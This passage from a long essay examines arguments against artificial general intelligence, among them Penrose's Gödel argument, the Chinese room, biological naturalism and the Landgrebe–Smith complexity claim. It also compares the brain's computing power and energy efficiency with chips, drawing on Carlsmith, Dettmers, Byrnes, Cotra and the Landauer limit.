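The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books and gave it a new form in the second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that some formal system F captures everything a mathematician can work out. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so on this supposition she knows that F is sound too. She can add to F the statement that she is F, which gives a larger sound system, F′. She can then see that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that formula, even though it should contain everything she can work out on the supposition that she is F. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no formal system captures her reasoning.

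A contradiction shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false, not necessarily the one about F. Chalmers thinks the most doubtful assumption is that she knows she is sound, and he argues that it leads to a contradiction by itself. Mathematicians' mistakes also give some reason to doubt it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and it stood until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890.

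Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this notion too vague. The notion also doesn't help Penrose if mathematicians can identify unassailable proofs only in hindsight, because his argument requires the mathematician to know now that her reasoning is sound.

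Penrose inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, hollow cylinders of protein that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, the proteins enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two or more arrangements, until gravity makes it collapse into one. The theory holds that these collapses influence thought.

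Even a slight interaction with the surroundings can destroy a superposition, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long superpositions could last in a brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 8 nanometres thick. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have all those ions on both sides of the membrane at once. A single collision with a water molecule would end an ion's superposition, because the ion's two positions are much further apart than the molecule's quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres.

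Tegmark estimated that a superposition in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, depending on the process, with microtubules at the longer end. The brain processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Even in microtubules, a superposition would therefore disappear at least ten billion times too soon to affect thinking.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but argued that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He had assumed superposed positions at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. Their theory requires a separation only about the size of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times smaller. With this and other corrections, they calculated that superpositions could last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴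 seconds. That is still too short, but they added that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might shield the superpositions, letting them last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. These longer times are much more speculative than the corrections to Tegmark's formula because they depend on this shielding.

Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, found the Penrose-Hameroff theory incompatible with decoherence, but thought that Tegmark's calculations for particular cases didn't refute every quantum account of the brain. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark's paper of the same title, defends a theory in which decoherence plays a constructive part, so short-lived superpositions don't count against it.

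The timing has limited importance for the debate about computers, because quantum computers compute the same functions as Turing machines. Microtubules that worked as quantum computers might make a digital simulation of the brain impractically slow, but they wouldn't enable the brain to do anything uncomputable. Penrose's argument also requires the collapse to follow a law that no program can reproduce. Chalmers points out that people who reject the argument from Gödel's theorem have little reason to believe such a law exists.

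### The Chinese room

In his best-known objection to thinking computers, John Searle assumes that they perform perfectly. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines being alone in a room with a rulebook in English, plenty of paper and a pencil. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by shape, follows the rules, and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker. But he understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program would do nothing that he doesn't do.

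Searle later generalized the argument. Programs manipulate symbols by their form, or syntax, while minds have thoughts with meaning, or semantics. The room is supposed to show that syntax alone is not enough for semantics. If so, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle's argument is therefore about understanding, and in later work he extended it to consciousness. The argument sets no limit on how well a machine can behave. Someone who needs a letter translated from Chinese could use the room, whether or not anyone or anything in it understands the letter.

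The best-known reply, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a defender can say that his head would then contain two barely connected sets of abilities. If someone asked him in Chinese what he wanted for lunch, he could give a sensible answer, but he couldn't say in English what the question had been. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing understands Chinese. It doesn't show that the system understands, and Searle rightly complained that people who simply insist that it must are assuming what they need to prove.

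Another reply is to put the program in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection to the things they stand for. Searle said that the man could work inside the robot, receiving the camera's signals as more symbols that he can't interpret. This is the same argument about the man, so anyone who accepted the systems reply can give that reply again.

Searle accepted that something other than a brain might think. He regarded the brain as a biological machine and compared a possible artificial mind to an artificial heart. His view, which he called biological naturalism, is that processes in the brain cause mental states, and that any artificial mind would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. He argued that running a program would not supply these powers, but he couldn't say what they were. Jerry Fodor objected that some connection between a thought and trees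 seems to make it a thought about trees, and that it is hard to see why the thought's chemistry should matter.

John Haugeland tested the idea with a thought experiment. Someone coats a Chinese speaker's neurons so that they can no longer stimulate one another. A tiny demon watches each neuron and stimulates its neighbours exactly when the neuron would have. The speaker carries on talking as before. Searle could say that she no longer understands, but she could still give people accurate directions.

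### Why a simulated storm is not wet

Searle also accused his opponents of confusing simulation with duplication. He wrote that no one expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench them, so no one should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

He was right about storms. A weather program contains only numbers that represent air and water, so it wouldn't make anything wet even if it calculated the path of every raindrop correctly.

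Calculation is different, because whether a process is a calculation depends on how it gets from one set of symbols to another. Suppose a program simulates a pocket calculator down to the voltage in every transistor. A user enters 3 + 4, and the simulated display shows 7. The program only simulates the calculator's voltages, which needn't occur anywhere in the computer that runs it, but it does add 3 and 4, and the user can rely on the answer when paying a bill.

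The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* uses the distinction between simulating a process and reproducing it to criticize AGI research. A trainee pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne at the end. The article compares researchers who hope to achieve AGI on computers to people who keep building better simulators in the hope of reaching London. It recommends building inorganic brain tissue that uses the same physical processes as the brain, including its electromagnetic fields.

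However, transport is a physical effect, like soaking, and intelligence is more like what the pilot does. If a program can work out how a good pilot would respond to a stall, engineers can connect it to the controls of a real aeroplane, and its decisions will be as useful as a person's. As with calculation, a program's correct route, proof or diagnosis is also as useful as a person's. A machine that has to build a table needs real arms as well, but engineers can provide them.

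Understanding and consciousness are harder to classify. Functionalists expect them to be like calculation, so anything with the right organisation would have them, while Searle thought they were more like the storm. The storm example can't establish which view is right, because it shows only that a computer can simulate some things without duplicating them.

### Does consciousness need a living body?

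Two papers from 2025 revive the idea that biology matters to consciousness. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that people expect intelligent machines to be conscious partly because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans. This expectation is anthropocentric, since other systems might have one without the other.

Seth also doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. An engineer can separate a computer's program from its hardware and run it on another machine. In a brain, activity constantly alters the tissue that carries it out, and no one can cleanly separate the two. Seth suggests that consciousness depends on being alive, and especially on how the brain predicts and regulates the body's state. He considers conscious AI unlikely if current methods continue, but more plausible in machines that are more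 like brains or living things.

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, Ned Block, who devised the example of the population of China, distinguishes the computations that a brain carries out from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. If consciousness depends only on the computations, a machine with the right program could be conscious, but if it also depends on the mechanisms, a machine could carry out the same computations and feel nothing. The creatures we most confidently call conscious all have both, so studying them can't easily show which is responsible.

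The best reply is to ask which biological feature matters and why. Without an answer, requiring biology risks being the chauvinism that Block himself described in 1978. But the question also applies to people who think computation is enough, since they can't point to a conscious computer, and the evidence leaves both views open.

Neither paper gives a reason to think an unconscious machine would fail at any task. To turn the claim about consciousness into an objection to AGI, someone would need to find an ability that requires consciousness and show that no unconscious process can produce the same results. Pointing out that people do the task consciously isn't enough, because people also play chess consciously and chess programs beat them.

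### Metabolism, neurons and energy

Other philosophers start from the physical details of living cells. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Peter Godfrey-Smith focuses on the chemical activity by which living things obtain energy and maintain themselves. Much of it happens in water at the scale of nanometres, where molecules constantly jostle one another. Cells exploit and channel this random motion, whereas computer designers try to keep it from affecting a chip.

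Godfrey-Smith uses these differences to question whether machines very unlike animals could have the kinds of mental states animals have. A computer model of a cell can follow the same abstract pattern as the cell without any of its chemical activity. His main concern is subjective experience, so his argument, like Searle's, is compatible with a machine performing well. A program can choose a good chess move without maintaining its own chemistry, as long as someone else supplies the electricity and replaces broken parts.

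Rosa Cao's *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022) challenges functionalists using their own assumptions. Functionalists often imagine a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. This sounds easy if a neuron only has to send a pulse when it receives enough pulses, but neurons also respond to many chemicals, change their connections and affect the cells around them in other ways. The more of these functions a replacement must perform, the fewer materials are suitable, until perhaps only something very like a neuron would work. A functionalist who counts every detail of what neurons do may therefore have to give up the idea that a mind could be made of almost any material.

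How much this matters for AGI depends on how much of the detail intelligence requires. A human heart releases a hormone that helps to regulate blood pressure. A mechanical heart doesn't, but it still pumps blood and can keep a patient alive. Cao's argument is strong against the idea that a chip could replace a neuron in a living brain in every respect. It is much weaker against the idea that a machine could solve the same problems as a person, because such a machine needs no part that corresponds to a neuron. Kirkpatrick's observation that neurons are more complex than transistors has the same limitation, since an engineer can use thousands of transistors to do the work of one neuron.

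Paul Thagard argues in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022) that real-world information processing needs energy, and that the amount depends on the material doing the processing. He concludes that thinking depends on its substrate, and that people shouldn't rely on substrate independence to show that AI is feasible.

Suppose someone tried to run a modern language model on a vast version of Babbage's mechanical computer. The gears could in principle carry out every step, but they would have to turn so many times, against so much friction, that the machine might wear out before it produced a word. The abstract description of the program leaves out these physical limits, because a theoretical Turing machine uses no energy and never wears out.

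A defender of substrate independence can reply that the thesis concerns only which substrates could support intelligence, not how much energy they would need. That reply saves the thesis in principle but concedes Thagard's point about feasibility. His argument also doesn't favour brains over every alternative. It counts against gears, but whether it counts against silicon depends on how much energy actual chips use and what they have to compute.

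These arguments suggest that intelligent performance would be more demanding for digital computers, but not impossible. If some chemical process inside neurons matters, a computer can simulate it, as long as the bold physical Church-Turing thesis holds for that process. The extra detail will take more calculations, and therefore more time and energy. Needing too much of either can still rule out a particular machine. A program that needs an hour to decide whether to brake can't drive a car, even if it always makes the right decision. But faster hardware or a simpler method might remove that limit.

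### Is the brain too complex to model?

The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe make the most sweeping claim about performance. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
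3. The human brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. Averaging over space and time loses information about a complex system, and the system's behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. In conversation, for example, what a woman says to her brother at dinner may depend on a promise he made ten years ago, and averaging over a million other dinners won't reveal that promise. They conclude that no sample of conversations could be adequate for training a machine to converse.

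The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two senses of "cannot". Nobody may know how to model complex systems fully with current mathematics, but it doesn't follow that nobody ever could. Landgrebe and Smith say AGI is impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is, but well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion. They also cite the result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. That result has been proved, whereas they offer no proof of their own claim. They admit that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, then rely on the authority of leading physicists who thought that the necessary revolution would never come. Rapaport observes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, though people later developed it.

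He also finds that the experts on complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite disagree with them. Stefan Thurner and his co-authors reject the claim that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as algorithmic.

Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a proof when they argue that the results of any approximate model will "deviate exponentially from reality". Their point is that small errors grow, as they do in a weather forecast. Rapaport seems to misread this as a point about problems that take too long to compute. But the argument is a weaker objection to AGI than Landgrebe and Smith suppose, because a machine can give sensible answers without matching those of any particular person. It can also correct its errors as it goes, as a cyclist stays upright without predicting every wobble.

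Rapaport's other main reply is that intelligence doesn't require a perfect model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith say that a self-driving car would need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and the relevant test is whether the car has fewer serious accidents than they do. People also misunderstand puns and respond badly in emergencies. These failures can't by themselves rule out machine intelligence if they don't rule out human intelligence.

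Leaving details out of a model can be an advantage. Rapaport takes an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a balloonist who tracked every atom of gas in her balloon would have far more information than she needed, and most of it would distract her. People routinely act on partial models of a complicated world. Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine would have to cope with the same world, but they don't explain why its models would have to be complete when ours aren't.

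The premise that AGI requires an emulation of the brain is the easiest to reject. AGI is a machine with a certain range of abilities, and emulation is only one possible way to build it. Rapaport says that concluding AGI will fail because emulation fails is like concluding that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He adds that there is no generic brain to emulate. People differ, and a machine needs only to get within the human range.

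Language models give this reply some practical support. Engineers build them by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, without working out how a brain produces speech. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network whose responses would suit a conversation as a whole. In 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably produced such responses, although he denied that it understood them. Its successors may not have the full range of human abilities, and Rapaport expected that statistical learning would have to be combined with other methods. But they do many things that Landgrebe and Smith thought would require a model of the brain.

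## What do the brain's energy use and computing power tell us about the limits for machines?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb. It is also one of the few guides to how much computing power a machine would need to do what a brain does. Researchers usually measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers written in a computer's version of scientific notation.

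### How people count the brain's operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He framed the question this way because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so no one can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts.

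His main method starts from the brain's mechanisms. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to thousands of other neurons across junctions called synapses. Each spike makes the receiving neuron a little more or less likely to fire, depending on the strength of the synapse. Carlsmith multiplies three numbers:

- The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
- Each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.
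- A computer needs perhaps 1 to 100 operations to reproduce what matters about each spike.

Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The simplest model needs only one operation per signal, to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's running total. The higher estimate also allows for the timing of signals and for learning, which Carlsmith considers one of the largest uncertainties.

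Estimates of the brain's computing power depend heavily on how often neurons fire, and the evidence for that rate comes partly from the brain's energy use. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 spikes a second would take more than the whole body uses. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, and many older estimates assumed that they usually do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. With one calculation a second per connection, it would have been 200 times lower.

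Another method is to find a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scale up the machine's computing power to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10^9 calculations a second, and matching the whole brain takes 10^14. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and the machine may not do everything the retina does. He also considers the physical limits on what a brain can do with its energy and, more briefly, how fast it moves information.

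Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warns that the evidence is far from conclusive. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. With so little evidence, experts tend to stay close to their starting assumptions, whether they start from a simple model of the neuron and ask for evidence that more detail matters, or start from the full biochemistry and ask for evidence that a model can leave any of it out.

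### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million times Carlsmith's central figure. He argued that a single neuron is about as complex as a convolutional network, a type of program that recognises images by passing small filters over them. Neurons receive most of their input on branching fibres called dendrites. These can produce spikes of their own, which strengthen the signals in neighbouring branches, so Dettmers counted the branches as processing signals, not just carrying them.

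His total is a product of the number of neurons, the number of updates a second, the synapses and branches on each neuron, and two factors of five for time. The fives come from research on perception. People take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, and Dettmers settled on five time steps. One set of round numbers that gives his total is:

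8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 updates a second × 10,000 synapses × 250 branches × 5 × 5 = 1.075 × 10^21.

Dettmers called this a lower bound because it leaves out much of what happens inside neurons, such as changes in their proteins and gene activity.

In 2021 the researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, asking what a computer would do with all these operations. For every neuron at every update, it would do a separate calculation for each pairing of a synapse with a branch, and repeat that calculation for every pairing of five recent moments at the synapse with five in the branch. But most synapses aren't on the branch they're paired with. A program could process each synapse once and then combine the results branch by branch. With the numbers above, that takes 10,000 + 250 steps instead of 10,000 × 250, about 240 times fewer.

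Byrnes also thought that the factor of 25 for time should be closer to 1, because a program can store each neuron's current state and update it without recalculating it from all the recent inputs. Finally, most synapses at any given moment haven't received a spike for hundreds of milliseconds, so a program can skip them and save roughly another factor of ten. Together these savings come to a factor of about 60,000 with the round numbers above, though Byrnes put it at about 50,000.

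Dividing Dettmers's total by 50,000 gives about 2 × 10^16, within Carlsmith's range. Byrnes asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate, since he was arguing only that Dettmers's estimate was too high. In December 2025 he added that he no longer endorsed many details in the first part of his post, but was more confident than ever in this criticism.

The criticism is persuasive because it hardly depends on disputed neuroscience. Dettmers may be right that dendrites do more than carry signals, but that is a reason to count more operations for each synapse or branch, not to multiply the number of synapses by the number of branches. His later, 2025 case against AGI relies on limits to chip progress.

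### Why enough is not the same as necessary

Carlsmith compares his project to planning a brick bridge across a river where the only existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks. The builders can be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but they don't know the minimum. Similarly, a good estimate of the computing needed to imitate a brain gives an amount that would be enough to do what the brain does, but some other method might need far less.

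This is why Dettmers's phrase "lower bound" is misleading. His figure could be too low for a complete simulation of a brain, because it leaves out proteins and genes, but it isn't the minimum computing power needed to write software or diagnose an illness. Byrnes gives an example from video games in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to get his program to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Less faithful imitations had run well enough for people to play the games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

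Dettmers anticipated the objection that better algorithms could need less computing power, and called it "rather arrogant". He argued that nobody knows how the brain learns, so nobody can claim to do better. He also argued that brain tissue uses so much energy that evolution must have been under strong pressure to make good use of it. He accepted that engineers don't have to copy every detail of the brain, just as aeroplanes don't copy birds, but asked which details they could leave out.

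If nobody knows how the brain learns, nobody knows how much of its machinery a machine would need, so this ignorance doesn't favour a high estimate. Anyone who treats 10^21 as a minimum has to give a reason to think that every method that uses less computation would fail.

Computers can already do some tasks with less computation than the brain uses. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than a person. Byrnes found this plausible because a chess program of that strength needs fewer than about 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. But chess may be unusually easy for computers. Christiano also told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to do at least some tasks using most of its resources and with close to the greatest possible efficiency.

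Byrnes thinks that 10^14 FLOP/s would be more than enough for AGI. In 2023 he put the chance at 75 per cent that a single high-end gaming computer of that year could run an AGI at human speed, if someone knew the right algorithm. The median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times higher, even though it was for a less demanding kind of AGI. Byrnes suggests that the forecasters may have had in mind a less efficient program, such as a much larger version of today's language models. Measuring the brain can't settle the question, because the answer depends on software that nobody has written.

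### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to turn brain estimates into a forecast was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Running a trained AI model takes much less computing than training it, so she estimated how much it would take to train a model that uses roughly as much computing as a brain. She compared several "biological anchors". One was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, which is 10^24 operations if it performs 10^15 a second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Another was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which she put at about 10^41 operations. Her central anchors, based on how much training neural networks seemed to need, were between about 10^30 and 10^36. After she added forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms, her median date was about 2050 for AI that would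 transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that forecasts of this kind had never worked. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He parodied the reasoning by saying that if a brain runs on 20 watts, AGI should have arrived when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts.

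The lifetime anchor has not worked as a threshold. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. That is ten times Cotra's figure for a lifetime, but GPT-4 scored only 27 per cent on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues built around a well-educated adult. The central anchors may have been too high. In 2022 Cotra brought her median date forward to about 2040. By 2026 METR had found that models could do software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, though no company had used anywhere near 10^30 operations to train one. Nobody can say which anchor was closest until people agree that the kind of AI Cotra was forecasting has arrived.

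Yudkowsky was right that no one could work out the date from a biological number, but his claim that such numbers are no guide at all now looks too strong. Language models became widely useful around the time developers began to train them with as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime. Cannell thinks this was to be expected, although a single match could also be a coincidence.

### The least energy a computation can use

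The brain's energy supply limits how much the brain can do each second, regardless of how neurons work. In the early 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy.

To see why, imagine a single gas molecule in a box. If the molecule is in the left half, it represents 0, and if it is in the right half, it represents 1. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 without knowing which half the molecule is in. One way to do this is to push a piston in from the right until the molecule can only be in the left half. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. At temperature T, a single molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks to half its original size gives kT ln 2. That energy ends up as heat in the surroundings,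 and no other method of erasure can do better on average. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is therefore:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

A brain that uses 20 joules a second can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith cites a 2016 estimate by Anders Sandberg of 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second. Sandberg's estimate is more than twice as high because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half of what the formula gives at body temperature.

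Real neurons don't come close to this limit. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by these factors gives very roughly 10^14 to 10^17 steps a second.

The ceiling applies to the brain's own irreversible steps, and simulating one of these steps could take many operations. The Moon, for example, loses very little energy as it orbits the Earth, so by Landauer's principle it erases very little information, but a program that predicts its position still has to do a lot of arithmetic. Carlsmith therefore doesn't consider the argument conclusive, though he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than the ceiling suggests.

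For the same reason, the limit doesn't refute Dettmers, but it restricts what his number could mean. A brain that performed 10^21 operations a second on 20 watts could erase only six or seven bits per operation, even if it wasted no energy. His number is therefore implausible as a count of the brain's own operations, though it could still be the computing power that one wasteful way of simulating the brain would need.

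The Landauer limit also doesn't apply to every computation. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) explain in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that it applies only to steps that destroy information. An AND gate destroys information because three different inputs produce an output of 0, so the input can't be recovered from that output. In 1973 Charles Bennett worked out how a computer could avoid such steps by keeping enough information to reverse every step. Noise would still cause errors, and removing them takes energy. But if only one step in a million goes wrong, the computer has to erase about 21 bits per million steps, rather than at least one bit per step. Cannell points out that reversible designs are slower, larger and more sensitive to noise than ordinary ones, and still face largely unsolved design problems.

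### Are brains more efficient than chips?

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, repeat the common claim that the brain is orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI. If efficiency means energy per operation, whether this is true depends on how many operations the brain performs. The table below compares a 20-watt brain with two Nvidia chips. The H100, from 2022, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at 700 watts, or about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. The later B200 does about 2.25 × 10^15 at 1,000 watts, or about 4.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation.

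| Assumed brain FLOP/s | Brain's energy per operation | 700-watt chip | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 × 10^-12 joules | about 3 times better | about 4.5 times better |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 joules | 35 times worse | about 22 times worse |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^-16 joules | 3,500 times worse | about 2,200 times worse |

If the low end of Carlsmith's range is right, chips have already overtaken the brain, but if the high end is right, they are still thousands of times behind. This uncertainty about the brain affects the comparison much more than using the newer chip does.

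The comparison also treats all operations as equal. The figures for both chips are for operations on 16-bit numbers, while Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for the signals at a synapse. Chips can do more operations a second on shorter numbers with the same power, so the table may understate the chips' efficiency.

Comparing chips with brains by FLOP/s alone may make chips look more capable than they are, because it ignores memory. A synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it, but a chip has to fetch most of its numbers from separate memory. Cannell estimates that a high-end chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but make only about 10^12 memory accesses, so part of the chip sits idle unless it uses each number it fetches about a thousand times. He also puts the brain's storage at about 10 terabytes, a hundred times that of such a chip, so a single chip could match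 the brain's FLOP/s and still be unable to hold the information the brain stores.

Neither power figure covers everything the system needs. A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and for moving data between chips. A brain needs a heart, lungs and a digestive system, and Reilly and Lloyd put the power of a whole human body at about 100 watts. Counting the body would make the brain's energy per operation five times higher.

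Chips are still far from any physical limit. According to Reilly and Lloyd, a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules for each irreversible logical operation, roughly 35,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. That leaves a lot of room for improvement in principle, but engineers may not be able to achieve it. As Thagard argued, the energy a computation needs depends on the material that carries it out.

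### Is human intelligence near a physical ceiling?

Several of the brain's limits come from being part of an animal. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes more than a millisecond to cross a brain. Light in an optical fibre crosses a 100-metre data centre in about half a microsecond. Carlsmith cites recordings in which human neurons briefly reached 453 spikes a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. It was also limited by food, and Dettmers notes that people could support such large brains only because they learned to cook. A computer, by contrast, can fill a warehouse and use millions of watts.

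Cannell nevertheless argues that the brain is close to the best possible design of its kind. He places it near a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. He estimates that the brain performs perhaps 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, which is 10^-13 joules each. Making it a million times more efficient would leave only 10^-19 joules for each operation, about 30 times the minimum for erasing one bit. Cannell considers this too little for an ordinary, irreversible computer, because a synaptic operation involves more than one bit and has to be reliable. He adds that nervous systems have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and that similar solutions have evolved in distantly related animals.

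Cannell was replying to Yudkowsky, who had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each spike. Yudkowsky also argued that a machine that can do a billion sequential steps per second could think with fewer total operations than a brain, which can do only about a hundred. Cannell answers that a modern chip has about 100 billion transistors, and that doing one step at a time leaves nearly all of them unused. If Yudkowsky meant only that the brain is far from the thermodynamic limit, Cannell agrees. They disagree about whether anyone could build something much more efficient without making it larger, slower or less reliable.

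Byrnes agrees with part of Cannell's conclusion. He expects better algorithms could save perhaps a factor of two, by leaving out functions such as smell, but not several orders of magnitude. He is less sure that neurons are the best material for running those algorithms. He thinks the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons, exists mainly to compensate for slow nerve signals. If so, a machine with faster signals might not need anything like it.

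Even if Cannell is right that the brain uses its energy well, a machine no more efficient than a brain could compute far more by running on a million times as much power. Cannell was arguing against the idea that an AI could suddenly become vastly more intelligent without much more hardware, and he says explicitly that the brain need not be perfectly optimised for intelligence.

The ultimate physical limits on computing are much further away. The faster a quantum system changes from one state to a clearly different one, the more energy it must have. The Margolus-Levitin theorem implies that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that turned all its mass into energy for computing. One kilogram is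 equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², which gives a limit of about 5 × 10^50 operations a second.

Nobody could use such a laptop, since its contents would resemble a nuclear explosion. The figure shows only that the laws of physics allow far more computation in a brain-sized object than any estimate of what a brain does. How much more intelligent a machine would become with more computation depends on the task. At noughts and crosses, for example, more computation would not help, because an ordinary adult can already play perfectly.

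### Measuring intelligence per joule

If operations are an uncertain unit, it might be better to compare brains and machines by what they achieve per unit of energy. Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures in bits per joule, one for learning and one for control.

The measure for learning is the information a system acquires about its surroundings, divided by the energy it uses. Suppose a robot explores a maze with ten junctions, and at each one the way out is equally likely to be left or right. The layout contains ten bits of information, one for each junction. If the robot starts out knowing nothing and uses four joules to learn the correct turn at eight junctions, it has learned two bits per joule. For a system that reuses its memory, the Landauer limit puts the maximum at about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature.

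The measure of control is based on how many different outcomes a system can bring about and detect within a fixed time. A robot arm that can reliably reach eight positions and tell them apart has three bits of control, because 2^3 = 8. Dividing this by the energy the arm uses gives another score in bits per joule.

Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a system can copy information into blank memory while releasing as little heat as one likes. The system could therefore appear to beat the Landauer limit if someone else had prepared the blank memory and nobody counted the energy that took. For this reason, they require testers to state which uses of energy they include. This would also prevent an unfair comparison between a chip without its cooling system and a brain without its body.

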